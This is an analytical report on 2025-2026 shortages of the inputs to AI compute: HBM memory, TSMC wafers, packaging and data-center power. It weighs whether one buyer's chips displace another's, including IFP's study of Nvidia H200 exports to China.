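HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. HBM became scarcer in 2025 just as packaging became easier to get, partly because each new accelerator carried more HBM. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, and its B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 288. The memory in eighteen H100s is enough for only five B300s, although each B300 does much more work.

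The four designers got much of their extra memory by replacing Chinese buyers. Chinese companies stocked up before new American export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December. After that, the controls largely kept them from buying more. According to Epoch AI's annual figures, Nvidia's share of HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, while AMD, Google and Amazon together kept about a fifth. Everyone else's share fell from about a third to a tenth, or from roughly $6 billion to $3.5 billion, in a market that nearly doubled.

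So Nvidia gained share mostly at the expense of buyers other than AMD, Google and Amazon, and US policy was a large part of the reason. This can't happen again on the same scale if those other buyers had only about 3% of the supply by the end of 2025. Any designer that wants a larger share would have to take it from Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon.

The shortage continued through 2026. In May, Epoch AI described all three memory makers as effectively sold out. In October, SK Hynix, which supplies about half of all HBM, said it expected the memory shortage to last through 2030. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), an account of the company's call with investors, reports that customers wanted more than twice what it could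 supply. Including orders still under negotiation, SK Hynix considers its capacity for both HBM and other DRAM effectively sold out through 2029.

"More than twice" may be an overstatement, because SK Hynix was speaking to investors, who like to hear about strong demand, and buyers who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. Wei said in July that he believed what each of TSMC's customers told him about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, if several chip designers hope to supply the same AI lab, each may order memory for the same business.

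Customers' behavior is better evidence of a memory shortage. Some have switched from twelve-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones, which SK Hynix described as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. The same number of memory chips makes 50% more stacks with eight layers than with twelve. A chip designer would be unlikely to accept less memory in its best products if it could buy all it wanted.

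This switch also means that a buyer can lose memory without losing any accelerators. Suppose a new lab's order leaves Google with less HBM, and Google responds by putting less in each TPU. Google's total compute in H100-equivalents, a measure that ignores memory, stays the same, but the TPUs may be noticeably worse at serving large models.

Memory makers can't expand quickly, because factories take years to build and each generation of memory is harder to make. SK Hynix told investors that more investment and more factories would not necessarily increase supply, because products such as HBM use more of a factory's resources. A new type of HBM also has to pass the accelerator designer's tests before it can be used in a particular chip. TechSoda argues that winning this approval now matters more than capacity. That is probably true for a memory maker competing for Nvidia's orders, but approval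 does much less to limit the total number of accelerators. Nvidia approved all three makers' latest HBM in June 2026, and memory was still short in October.

For delivery in the next few months, then, a new order's HBM almost certainly comes from another AI chip.

### Processor wafers

TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors, using manufacturing processes it calls 5-nanometer, 3-nanometer and, since late 2025, 2-nanometer (smaller numbers are newer). Phones, PCs and networking equipment also use chips made with these processes. Epoch AI estimates that the four AI designers used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Its other estimates for 2025 range from 10% to 12%, depending partly on how long before sale it assumes TSMC made each processor. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four designers combined.

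TSMC's factories were busy in those years, so other customers were using the remaining 89%. But the AI designers could have doubled their purchases by taking about an eighth of those customers' wafers. They couldn't have done anything similar with HBM. Epoch AI considered wafers a softer limit because AI designers could get more by outbidding other customers, without waiting for new factories.

Wafers have become much scarcer since then. Many accelerators in 2025 used the 5-nanometer family. Newer ones, including Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, use 3-nanometer wafers, which made up only about 40% of the combined supply at the end of 2025. AI data centers also need more conventional processors to run software agents. TSMC said in July that it was working with customers to divide wafers between these processors, GPUs and other accelerators. One AI company may therefore gain wafers that would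 otherwise have been used for processors in another AI company's servers, even if no accelerator maker loses any.

In the same call, an analyst asked whether demand for 3-nanometer and newer wafers was more than 30% to 50% above supply. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big". *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that by October he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded. In late November, *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (DIGITIMES, 2026) still described advanced capacity as short.

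TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a new process and bring it to high-volume production. Adding capacity for an existing process is quicker but still takes years, and chipmaking machines are also in short supply. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that equipment makers blamed this shortage on a lack of components from their own suppliers. TSMC is building more 3-nanometer factories, but in the meantime it is converting 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer chips, which leaves less capacity for customers who still need the older process.

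An AI chip designer can't get a phone maker's wafers just by outbidding it, because TSMC has to agree to move capacity from one customer to another. Wei said TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers couldn't survive it. He contrasted TSMC's gross margin of about 68% with the 86% he attributed to memory makers. Apple is one of TSMC's largest customers, and Chen reports that Apple and Nvidia still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity in September, although Amazon's chip division had recently gained some 3-nanometer production.

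Phone makers don't seem to have lost much of their capacity at TSMC so far. TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips rose 10% in the third quarter of 2026, according to AlphaSense, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 22%. Part of the increase for phones may reflect higher prices or the usual autumn launches. Phones still brought in about a fifth of TSMC's revenue, so AI designers could take some of that capacity. Some of the wafers for a new AI chip order can probably still come from non-AI products, but less easily than in 2025.

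### Can an AI order take parts from phones and PCs?

Wafers taken from phones are of little use without HBM and packaging. Suppose memory is the scarcest part, and a lab's new order for 100,000 accelerators gets its processors from wafers meant for phones. The HBM still has to come from supply meant for another designer's accelerators. That designer now has no memory for 100,000 of its processors, so it orders fewer, and TSMC can return the wafers to the phone maker. After some delay and waste, the whole loss falls on another AI chip buyer, which gets 100,000 fewer accelerators.

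The result is the same if packaging is the limit, because packaging capacity also goes almost entirely to AI chips. Whether memory or packaging is scarcer, which TechSoda and Wei disagree about, therefore has little effect on how much compute rivals lose in the short run. The limit may also differ between chip designers, if one has secured plenty of memory and another plenty of packaging. Which is scarcer matters more over the next few years, because TSMC increased its packaging capacity by about 70% in 2025, while SK Hynix expects memory to stay short until the end of the decade. If memory is the limit, even a rapid expansion of packaging would do little to reduce the share that a new lab takes from others.

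Shortages of smaller parts can also delay production. Wei said in June that supply restrictions "are everywhere", and in July that TSMC was short of machines for testing finished chips. Power-management chips were also in short supply, though they are made in much older factories.

AI orders are most likely to take supply from phones and PCs through DRAM production. The companies that make HBM also make the memory in these devices, and over a year or more they can shift factory capacity to HBM. Wei expected PC makers to respond to the memory shortage by selling machines with less memory and lower specifications. Phones and PCs that aren't built for lack of memory don't need processors, so the shortage may also free some of TSMC's wafers.

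This would allow more accelerators to be built without taking them from other AI users, though perhaps fewer than the total amount of DRAM suggests. AI servers use ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, and SK Hynix's sales of server memory have also been growing. If the company switched those production lines to HBM, there would be more accelerators but less memory for the servers that hold them.

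## Is data-center power a shared pool?

An accelerator can't be used until someone installs it in a building that can power and cool it. If the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier examples were Nvidia GB200s, they and their servers would need about 209 megawatts, not including cooling.

Most data centers get their power from the grid. High-voltage lines carry it to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and the local utility has to agree to supply the amount the data center needs. A developer that can't get an agreement soon enough can generate power on site, which requires turbines or engines, fuel, and emissions permits. The newest accelerators also need liquid cooling. Partly for this reason, Meta has abandoned its old data-center design and now puts servers in tents that it aims to build in six months, according to *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), TBPN Digest's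 summary of an interview with an analyst.

Rivals share some of the inputs to data-center power but not others. A site with a working substation usually serves one tenant, so when a lab rents it, rivals can't use it. Spare capacity on a regional grid is open to anyone who applies in that region. Turbines and transformers come from a few manufacturers that sell worldwide.

Unlike high-bandwidth memory, electricity goes mostly to users outside AI. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. A lab that needs more power can therefore often get power that would otherwise have gone to users outside AI.

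### Waiting for the grid

Before a utility connects a large new customer, it studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the load, and it may have to build more. Suppose a region can connect 600 megawatts over the next three years, and three developers each want 300. The third has to wait for new lines. If a new lab has one of the first two places, it may have delayed a rival by several years, but a rival that applied in another state is unaffected.

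The longest reported waits are in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that data centers there now wait up to seven years for power. New transmission lines take even longer in some places. IFP, another think tank, cites ten-year delays in getting permits for them and in connecting new power plants.

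TBPN Digest reports that AI labs have asked to connect roughly one terawatt to the US grid. That is more than thirty times the combined capacity of the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025, so most of it will probably never be built. A developer can apply in several places for one project and keep whichever connection comes first. The utility still has to study the extra applications, so a lab may lengthen a rival's wait in a region where it never builds.

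Some companies have contracted directly with nuclear plants. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* lists 1.92 gigawatts for Amazon through 2042, up to 6.6 gigawatts for Meta, and a 20-year deal under which Microsoft is paying to revive Three Mile Island. A revived reactor adds to the electricity supply. A contract with a reactor that is already running, like Amazon's, leaves its former customers to find power elsewhere. Most of those customers are homes and ordinary businesses, which will usually still get electricity but may pay more for it.

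### Turbines and transformers

The world's three big makers of gas turbines have sold years of production in advance. Jaffe (2026), writing for the training company EUCI, reported in August that GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts under contract, Siemens Energy 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi 35 gigawatts of its large models alone. GE Vernova was then quoting delivery in 2031. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that by late October GE Vernova had 122 gigawatts under contract and had begun selling production slots for 2032. The company had shipped 5 gigawatts in the previous three months. At that rate, filling the existing contracts would take about six years.

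The wait for a Siemens Energy gas turbine was three years or more in August (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). In November, the company thought high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

GE Vernova expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50% more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. Some of the increase may reflect a different mix of products, but a large price rise and a lengthening queue suggest that turbine output can't increase much yet. There are signs that it can increase over a longer period. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) notes that Mitsubishi is upgrading its turbine production to meet demand from AI data centers, and that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in US turbine orders.

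When a lab jumps the queue for gas turbines, rival labs probably lose well under half of what it gains. About 80% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are traditional buyers such as utilities, and 20% are buying for data centers. If orders were in the same proportion, a lab that jumped the queue with a one-gigawatt order would delay about 800 megawatts for traditional buyers and 200 for other data centers. The data-center share could be higher, because the percentages count customers and data-center developers may place larger orders than average. Some utilities are also buying turbines to supply data centers, so part of their delay would reach AI companies too. The estimate of well under half, rather than 20%, allows for both possibilities.

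Transformers have a similar mix of buyers, since every utility needs them. Siemens Energy plans to expand transformer production by 50% by 2030, or roughly 10% a year. AI companies need much faster growth than that, and they can get it by buying a larger share of the output, but other customers then wait longer to replace old equipment or connect new homes.

### Generating power on site

On-site generation lets a developer avoid the grid queue, usually at a higher price. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives rough costs for a one-gigawatt site: $10 billion for the building and its equipment, $20 billion for the chips, and $3.5 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate, for a gas plant large enough to power it. The plant is about a tenth of the total, so if it cost 50% more, the whole project would cost only about 5% more.

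Delay costs far more than that. If chips have a useful life of five years, leaving $20 billion worth of them idle for one year wastes about $4 billion, which is more than the power plant cost. CSIS reports that developers care much more about getting power soon than about its price. They can therefore outbid most other turbine buyers if the manufacturer will sell them an earlier place in the queue.

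Epoch AI estimates that a large power plant takes two to three years to build, assuming the turbines arrive. Developers who need power sooner use smaller machines, such as turbines based on jet engines or generators delivered by road. The jet-engine designs made up a larger share of GE Vernova's orders in the third quarter. These smaller machines are useful for a few hundred megawatts, but a campus of several gigawatts would need a great many.

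### Does power limit AI growth in the United States?

CSIS claims that hyperscalers can't get enough electricity to run the chips they already have. If so, a lab that buys more chips doesn't reduce its rivals' running compute, because the rivals couldn't have powered those chips. It takes powered sites from them instead. Anthropic also argued in a 2025 policy report that power is a serious limit. It estimated that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, far more than the whole world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, and named the grid, permits and equipment as obstacles. Anthropic would benefit from the faster permits it recommended, but the waits in Northern Virginia and at the turbine makers are real regardless.

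Epoch AI disagreed in a December 2025 newsletter, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The costs above give one reason to agree. Power is cheap compared with chips, so AI companies can pay for alternatives that a factory or a town could not afford. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* predicts that gas turbines and engines will supply most of the new power for AI over the next two to five years, and argues that the industry has the technical capacity to produce the gas, pipelines and machines.

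Labs can also choose where to build, so a seven-year queue for power in Virginia matters less to a lab that can build in Texas. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. Serving users is easier to split across sites than training is.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) takes a position between these two, arguing that America has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty getting it to them. This explanation fits the evidence better than a simple energy shortage does, and it implies that the limit is local and temporary, though it could last for years.

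If most operators had chips they couldn't power, they would eventually order fewer, and memory makers would have unsold memory. But memory makers were sold out through 2026. This isn't conclusive, because some of their customers may be ordering now for sites that will open in two years. Rising GPU rental prices don't settle the question either, because rent covers both the chip and its power, and a shortage of either would raise it. Chips were probably the tighter limit for the industry as a whole in 2026, while power was the limit for particular companies and regions.

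### Whose power did Colossus 1 use?

xAI built Colossus 1, its Memphis data center, in 2024, after trying to get compute for its Grok 3 model from Oracle's cloud and deciding it could go faster with its own. According to Epoch AI, it finished the first phase, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when one to two years would be typical. The site needed around 300 megawatts. The wait for that much power from the grid was too long, so xAI rented gas generators that can travel by road, which CSIS gives as an example of how much more developers value speed than price.

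There is little sign that this took power from a rival lab. Any other lab that wanted to build in Memphis would have faced the same wait for the grid, and could also have rented generators and built somewhere else. While the site ran on its own generators, it took no electricity from the grid's other customers. But an oil company or a utility repairing storm damage might have rented those generators, and other buyers could have used the gas they burned. The site did compete with other users in the region for any power it later drew from the grid. Most of the loss therefore fell on users outside AI, and some of the power was new.

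When Anthropic leased the whole site in 2026, it didn't need new turbines or a place in a queue. All of the power it gained there had been xAI's. xAI had taken almost no power from rival labs when it built the campus, but Anthropic's lease took the site's whole capacity from a rival. A gigawatt figure in an announcement doesn't show whether the power came from a rival.

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is closer to the usual pace. Its developer, Crusoe, aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after construction began, and about 0.3 gigawatts were running by April of that year. Works in Progress expects the campus to cost well over $40 billion. A lab that lost such a site shortly before it opened would have trouble finding another of that size within a year, however much it offered.

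### When power is the limit on the next gigawatt

A lab's next gigawatt starts running when both the chips and a powered site are ready, so the later of the two determines the start date. Suppose a cloud company has a site that will be ready in March and chips that will arrive in September. Another buyer could use the site for those six months without reducing the company's compute. If the chips arrive in March and the site is ready in September, the company could give up some of the chips for those six months without losing any compute, but losing the site would greatly reduce its compute.

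Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center that costs several billion dollars takes one to two years, and building a very large one takes up to three. On those figures, power and construction would limit any lab that started from nothing. But the estimates predate the worst of the memory shortage, and cloud companies start building long before they know which lab will rent the site. A lab that rents a nearly finished site is more likely to be waiting for chips. Power is still the limit for a lab that wants a gigawatt in Northern Virginia and has no place in the queue for grid power.

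Newer chips can partly offset a power limit because they do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. A rival that loses a site can recover part of the lost compute by upgrading the chips at its other sites, but only if it can get the new chips.

If a rival loses both chips and a site to the same new lab, the two losses shouldn't be added together. If Google loses 100,000 accelerators and the 209-megawatt site where it would have put them, it loses the compute of 100,000 accelerators. It would lose the same amount if it lost only the chips or only the site and found no replacement.

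Whether power is a shared pool also depends on how far ahead the lab buys. If it wants a gigawatt within a year, it needs a site that is already nearly complete, and the other bidders are mostly cloud and AI companies. In that case, power is nearly as much a shared pool as memory is. If it wants the gigawatt in the early 2030s, it can order turbines now, choose a region with a short grid-connection queue or pay for new power lines, and the buyers it delays will mostly be utilities and their customers.

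## Do chips made for one buyer reduce supply for another?

The closest study, IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), is about countries rather than labs. It examines whether making Nvidia's H200 for Chinese companies leaves American customers with fewer chips. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. By 2026 it was a generation behind Nvidia's best accelerators, though Chinese chips still couldn't match it.

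IFP wrote the report to help officials put American buyers first, so it had a reason to look hard for American losses. But its method applies to any two buyers who depend on the same suppliers.

### The rule that raised the question

American export controls had kept the H200 out of China until December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses such exports, set the terms a month later in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau had refused these licenses by default, but it now reviews each application separately for chips up to about the level of the H200.

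A seller has to certify that its exports to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States. Its total exports of a chip to China also can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American users. IFP estimates that this cap allowed about 790,000 H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million.

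The certification about factory capacity amounts to a promise that the displacement fraction is zero, at least for American users. The bureau didn't explain how to check that, so IFP proposed a test.

### Shared parts and shared factories

IFP distinguishes chips that already exist from chips that have yet to be made. Selling an existing chip to China takes it away from American customers only if one of them would have bought it at the price China was offered.

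Under IFP's test, making new chips for a Chinese buyer reduces the supply for American customers only if three conditions hold. The two buyers' chips must share an input, such as memory. That input must be in short supply. And without the Chinese order, it would have gone into chips for American customers. If memory is plentiful, its makers can supply both buyers. American buyers also lose nothing if memory is scarce but would otherwise have gone into Chinese phones.

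Chips can share an input in two ways. The first, unit rivalry, means they use the same finished part. The H200 and the B200, a newer Nvidia chip from the Blackwell generation, both use eight-layer stacks of a type of high-bandwidth memory called HBM3e, so each stack that goes into an H200 leaves one fewer for B200s. Nvidia decides how to divide its stacks between the two chips, so it can shift them quickly without any change from its suppliers.

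In capacity rivalry, buyers need different parts that are made on largely the same equipment. Amazon's Trainium3 uses twelve-layer memory stacks that won't fit an H200, but memory makers build the stacks for both from the same memory chips on much the same machines. TSMC's 4-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes also share 85% to 90% of their tools.

Competition for manufacturing capacity takes longer to affect other buyers than competition for the same parts, because a supplier has to change what it makes. Memory makers negotiate volumes six to twelve months ahead, and TSMC's customers start discussing advanced capacity two to three years ahead. The Institute for Progress (IFP) therefore expects a short run of H200s to affect mainly chips that use the same parts, and sustained production to affect many more chips.

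### Chips already in stock

Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling them to China would deprive American customers of chips. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to Blackwell. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had denied the two chips were sold out after Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, appeared to suggest that they were (*Nvidia says its H100 H200 GPUs are not sold out*).

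Cloud companies, however, were renting out all the H200s they had, and the median hourly price of renting one rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 during 2025. A cloud company that already has an H200 running can keep renting it out at little cost, but a company filling a new data center would usually prefer to use its limited power for Blackwells.

Price makes the answer less certain. Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s at about $27,000 each, while online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000, so some American buyers might have bought them at the Chinese price. But IFP also cites industry sources who say the price for some customers was $17,000 to $19,000, and those customers would have had little reason to pay $27,000.

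IFP's standard for a diversion is met if even one American customer would have paid the Chinese price. That suits a rule that forbids any delay, but it doesn't show how many chips Americans lose. IFP recommends that the bureau find out by asking sellers for their unfilled orders, prices and delivery times, none of which is public.

### New chips, and how much computing power they cost

IFP found strong evidence that producing new H200s for China diverts supply from American buyers. Every leading American accelerator shares at least one input with the H200, and wafers, memory and packaging were all in short supply in 2026. American demand was also large enough to absorb any capacity freed by a cancelled Chinese order. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, expected at least $1 trillion in sales of Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, through 2027, and still thought Nvidia would fall short of demand.

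TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier. The semiconductor research firm thought Chinese orders would compete directly with existing customers' orders and might let Nvidia raise its prices.

IFP measured the possible loss by counting memory stacks. An H200 has six and a B200 has eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200.

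| | 100,000 H200s | 75,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stacks per chip | 6 | 8 |
| Total memory stacks | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Trillion 8-bit operations per second, per chip | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | about 171,000 |

Each unit of computing power that China gains therefore reduces the supply elsewhere by about 1.7 units. The displacement fraction is 100% measured in memory but 170% in compute, because the scarce memory goes into a slower chip.

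The speeds in this calculation are comparable because IFP's figures for both chips count all the arithmetic. TechInsights gives the H200 a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second, exactly twice IFP's figure, by assuming that the chip can skip half the arithmetic because many of the values are zero. Combining TechInsights' figure for the H200 with IFP's for the B200 would give a ratio of 0.85 and lead to the wrong conclusion that total compute rises.

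One sentence in IFP's report mistakenly lists the B200 among the chips with twelve-layer memory stacks. The rest of the report, including the calculation, correctly uses eight layers. The later B300, which has eight stacks of twelve layers, may be more relevant, since Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that the GB300, which is built around the B300, accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell revenue.

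A B300 contains 96 memory chips, compared with 48 in an H200. If memory chips limit production, making 100,000 H200s delays only 50,000 B300s. Assuming that a B300 is about as fast as a B200 at 8-bit arithmetic, the ratio falls from 1.7 to about 1.1. IFP's figure for Trainium3, a loss of nearly two units for each unit China gains, also counts stacks but not layers. Counting memory chips instead gives about 1.3. IFP's method would still be right if the limit were a step that takes equally long for short and tall stacks, but most of the work of stacking increases with the number of layers.

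Some of the loss also falls outside the United States, which has about 75% of the world's AI compute by IFP's estimate. If the same share of the missing B200s would have gone to the United States, it loses about 1.3 units for each unit China gains. For B300s, the figure is about 0.85, so China gains slightly more than the United States loses. It is therefore much more certain that the United States loses some compute than that it loses more than China gains.

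Comparing the chips by arithmetic speed also exaggerates the difference for some work. Both columns of the table use 600,000 memory stacks, so the two sets of chips have about the same amount of memory. When memory limits how many users a model can serve, 75,000 B200s may not be 1.7 times as useful as 100,000 H200s.

Nvidia reportedly made about 250,000 H200s for China between January and early March 2026. On IFP's assumptions, making them meant up to 187,500 fewer B200s for other buyers. But Nvidia couldn't deliver most of the H200s intended for China. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 were in storage because Beijing wanted its companies to rely less on American technology.

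If those chips came from unsold 2025 stock, storing them took little supply from American customers. If Nvidia made them all in 2026, they used memory that could have gone into 450,000 B200s, and nobody is using the chips made instead. The actual loss is probably between these two cases, since the unsold stock and the known new production were both large.

### The switch to Vera Rubin

In early March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the capacity at TSMC to Vera Rubin, its next generation of hardware. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report. IFP considers the switch direct evidence that H200s take capacity from American customers.

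If the report is right, it's the best evidence for IFP's third condition, because once the Chinese orders were in doubt, Nvidia used the capacity for a product that American companies were waiting for instead of leaving it idle or giving it up to a phone maker.

Nvidia's switch from H200s to Rubins is weaker evidence of how many Rubins it gives up to make each H200. According to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia switched because of regulatory limbo between the American and Chinese governments, so American customers didn't necessarily outbid Chinese ones. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* also lists Rubin on a 3-nanometer process, while the H200 uses a 4-nanometer one. Nvidia may have exchanged one reservation at TSMC for another, or TSMC may have planned to convert machines from one process to the other.

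Less than two weeks later, Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production because it had licenses and orders from many Chinese customers (Axios, *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*, 2026). TSMC is unlikely to have converted much equipment in that time, so Nvidia probably moved its claim on future capacity instead.

### Can Nvidia make both?

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argues in CSIS's *Export Controls* that there is no trade-off between producing Nvidia's H200 and Vera Rubin chips. He says the two have separate supply chains, production can't practically shift from one to the other, and Nvidia can make both as demand requires.

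His case is strongest on packaging. The H200 and Rubin use different versions of CoWoS, which share some equipment but need different wiring layers. IFP also reports that another company, Amkor, was doing most of the packaging of H200s for China, which reduces the load on TSMC. But TSMC said its packaging was sold out into 2026, and Google's TPU v7 uses the same version of CoWoS as the H200, so H200s could still take packaging from an American chip. Even with spare packaging, an H200 would displace another chip if its memory or wafers had to come from that chip's supply.

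The H200 uses HBM3e, a high-bandwidth memory made by the same three companies that supply the rest of the industry. Howell mistakenly contrasts Rubin's HBM4, from Samsung and SK Hynix, with "TSMC HBM3" in the H200, but TSMC doesn't make high-bandwidth memory.

The mistake matters because Howell's argument depends on the two chips having different suppliers. He is right that the parts aren't interchangeable, since an HBM3e stack can't replace an HBM4 stack in a finished chip. But SK Hynix and Micron, which together have nearly 80% of the market, each use a single process to make the memory chips for both types. A wafer that becomes H200 memory could have become Rubin memory instead. Production can't be switched perfectly, because Samsung uses a different process for HBM4 and some later steps differ between the two types at all three companies.

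The chips also compete for wafer production, though this effect is slower. TSMC has been converting older lines to 3-nanometer production, and continued H200 orders give it a reason to leave some of them unconverted. Howell leaves out Blackwell, which shares far more with the H200 than Rubin does. He also says Nvidia is prioritizing capacity for newer chips, which it would not need to do if the supply chains were separate.

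Nvidia worded its position more carefully, telling Reuters that licensed sales to China would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States". It had to certify something similar to get the licenses it wanted. But the statement could be true even if American users lose chips. If Nvidia books extra memory and TSMC capacity for H200s, it can still supply its own customers while Google, Amazon or AMD gets less. The export rule covers this case because it protects factory capacity for all American users, not just Nvidia's customers.

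Other commentators expected little effect because few chips would be sold. In Network World's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China*, Forrester analyst Charlie Dai said that most companies outside China would see minimal disruption, since China favored its own chips. Howell notes that Nvidia didn't expect meaningful shipments soon.

Sales were larger than that for a time. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter to October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips. This is small next to Nvidia's total output, but the size of an order doesn't determine what share of its chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

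Because of the memory shortage, power is unlikely to be the main bottleneck for AI at most American companies in 2026. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* argues that power, not chips, is the main bottleneck, and supports the sales partly for that reason.

### From countries to labs

A new lab that buys the same accelerator as its rivals competes with them more directly than China does. While supply is short, each chip it buys leaves one fewer for them. IFP's ratio of 1.7 doesn't apply to Anthropic's purchases, because it comes from making an old chip with memory that could have gone into a new one.

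Much of Anthropic's compute comes from Trainium chips and TPUs, while OpenAI and xAI mostly use Nvidia's chips. All of these chips compete for memory, so while memory is short, a lab's purchases reduce its rivals' compute even if they use a different brand. Based on IFP's count of memory stacks, the memory in one H200 could provide 1.7 H200s' worth of compute if used in B200s, or about 1.9 if used in Trainium3s. If Anthropic gets Trainium3s made with memory that would have gone into B200s, a rough estimate is that others lose about 0.9 units of compute for each unit it gains, or about 1.3 when counting memory chips instead of stacks.

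Which rival loses can depend on where the capacity for the additional chips comes from. IFP considers two cases. If Nvidia makes the chips within its existing allocation, its other customers wait longer, and xAI, which uses almost nothing but Nvidia chips, is especially exposed. If a designer wins additional capacity from suppliers, the customers of every other designer can lose supply. A larger order for Amazon's Trainium chips could similarly use Amazon's existing allocation or take capacity from Nvidia's, and a contract between Amazon and Anthropic wouldn't show which.

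IFP's third condition is much harder to meet for labs than for countries. To show that the United States loses chips, IFP only has to show that some American user would have had them. American users include Anthropic, advertisers, banks and universities. If Anthropic's order delays a bank's chips, an American customer has lost supply, but no rival lab has. Frontier labs could therefore lose few chips even when the American loss under IFP's test is large.

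IFP's test would also miss cases where a new lab wins customers from its rivals, who then order fewer chips even though no input is in short supply. IFP could reasonably treat Chinese companies' H200 orders as additional demand because those companies couldn't legally buy B200s, but a new lab's orders may replace some of its rivals' orders.

A lab that buys unsold older chips takes fewer chips from its rivals than a lab that orders new production, as long as it has somewhere to put them. If it installs them in a powered site that a rival wanted for Blackwell chips, the rival still loses compute.

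IFP assumes that suppliers don't respond to demand at all, so its calculation can't show how much they do. This is why IFP describes its figures as maximums. If suppliers found an extra 10% of the stacks, the number of delayed B200s would fall from 75,000 to 67,500.

A small increase in AI chip supply is plausible even within a year. IFP cites reports that Nvidia would cut production of some gaming GPUs by 30% to 40% to free memory for AI chips, so part of an AI buyer's gain could come from supply that would have gone to gamers. The increase could be much larger over a longer period. SK Hynix and Micron were building new memory factories that IFP didn't expect to reach mass production before 2027, and Reuters reported that Nvidia had told Chinese clients it planned to add H200 capacity. IFP's finding of near-complete displacement is therefore best applied to chips that a lab wanted in 2026,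 not to those it ordered that year for 2029.

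## Who goes without when a frontier lab gets more compute?

Suppliers could expand supply so little in 2026 that nearly every accelerator a frontier lab gained that year left someone else without one. Who lost out depended on how suppliers allocated what they had, which varied by supplier.

### Early orders and high prices

TSMC could have raised its prices until orders fell to what it could make. In June 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, was asked whether the company could charge more. He said he would "like to do that" but that the company would refrain, according to The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand would like to hike prices*. *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand* (Morales, 2026) describes this as a promise to keep prices stable. The Star-Telegram interprets it more narrowly, as ruling out the abrupt increases that memory makers had imposed.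 TSMC's prices may therefore still rise, but probably not by enough to reduce demand to capacity.

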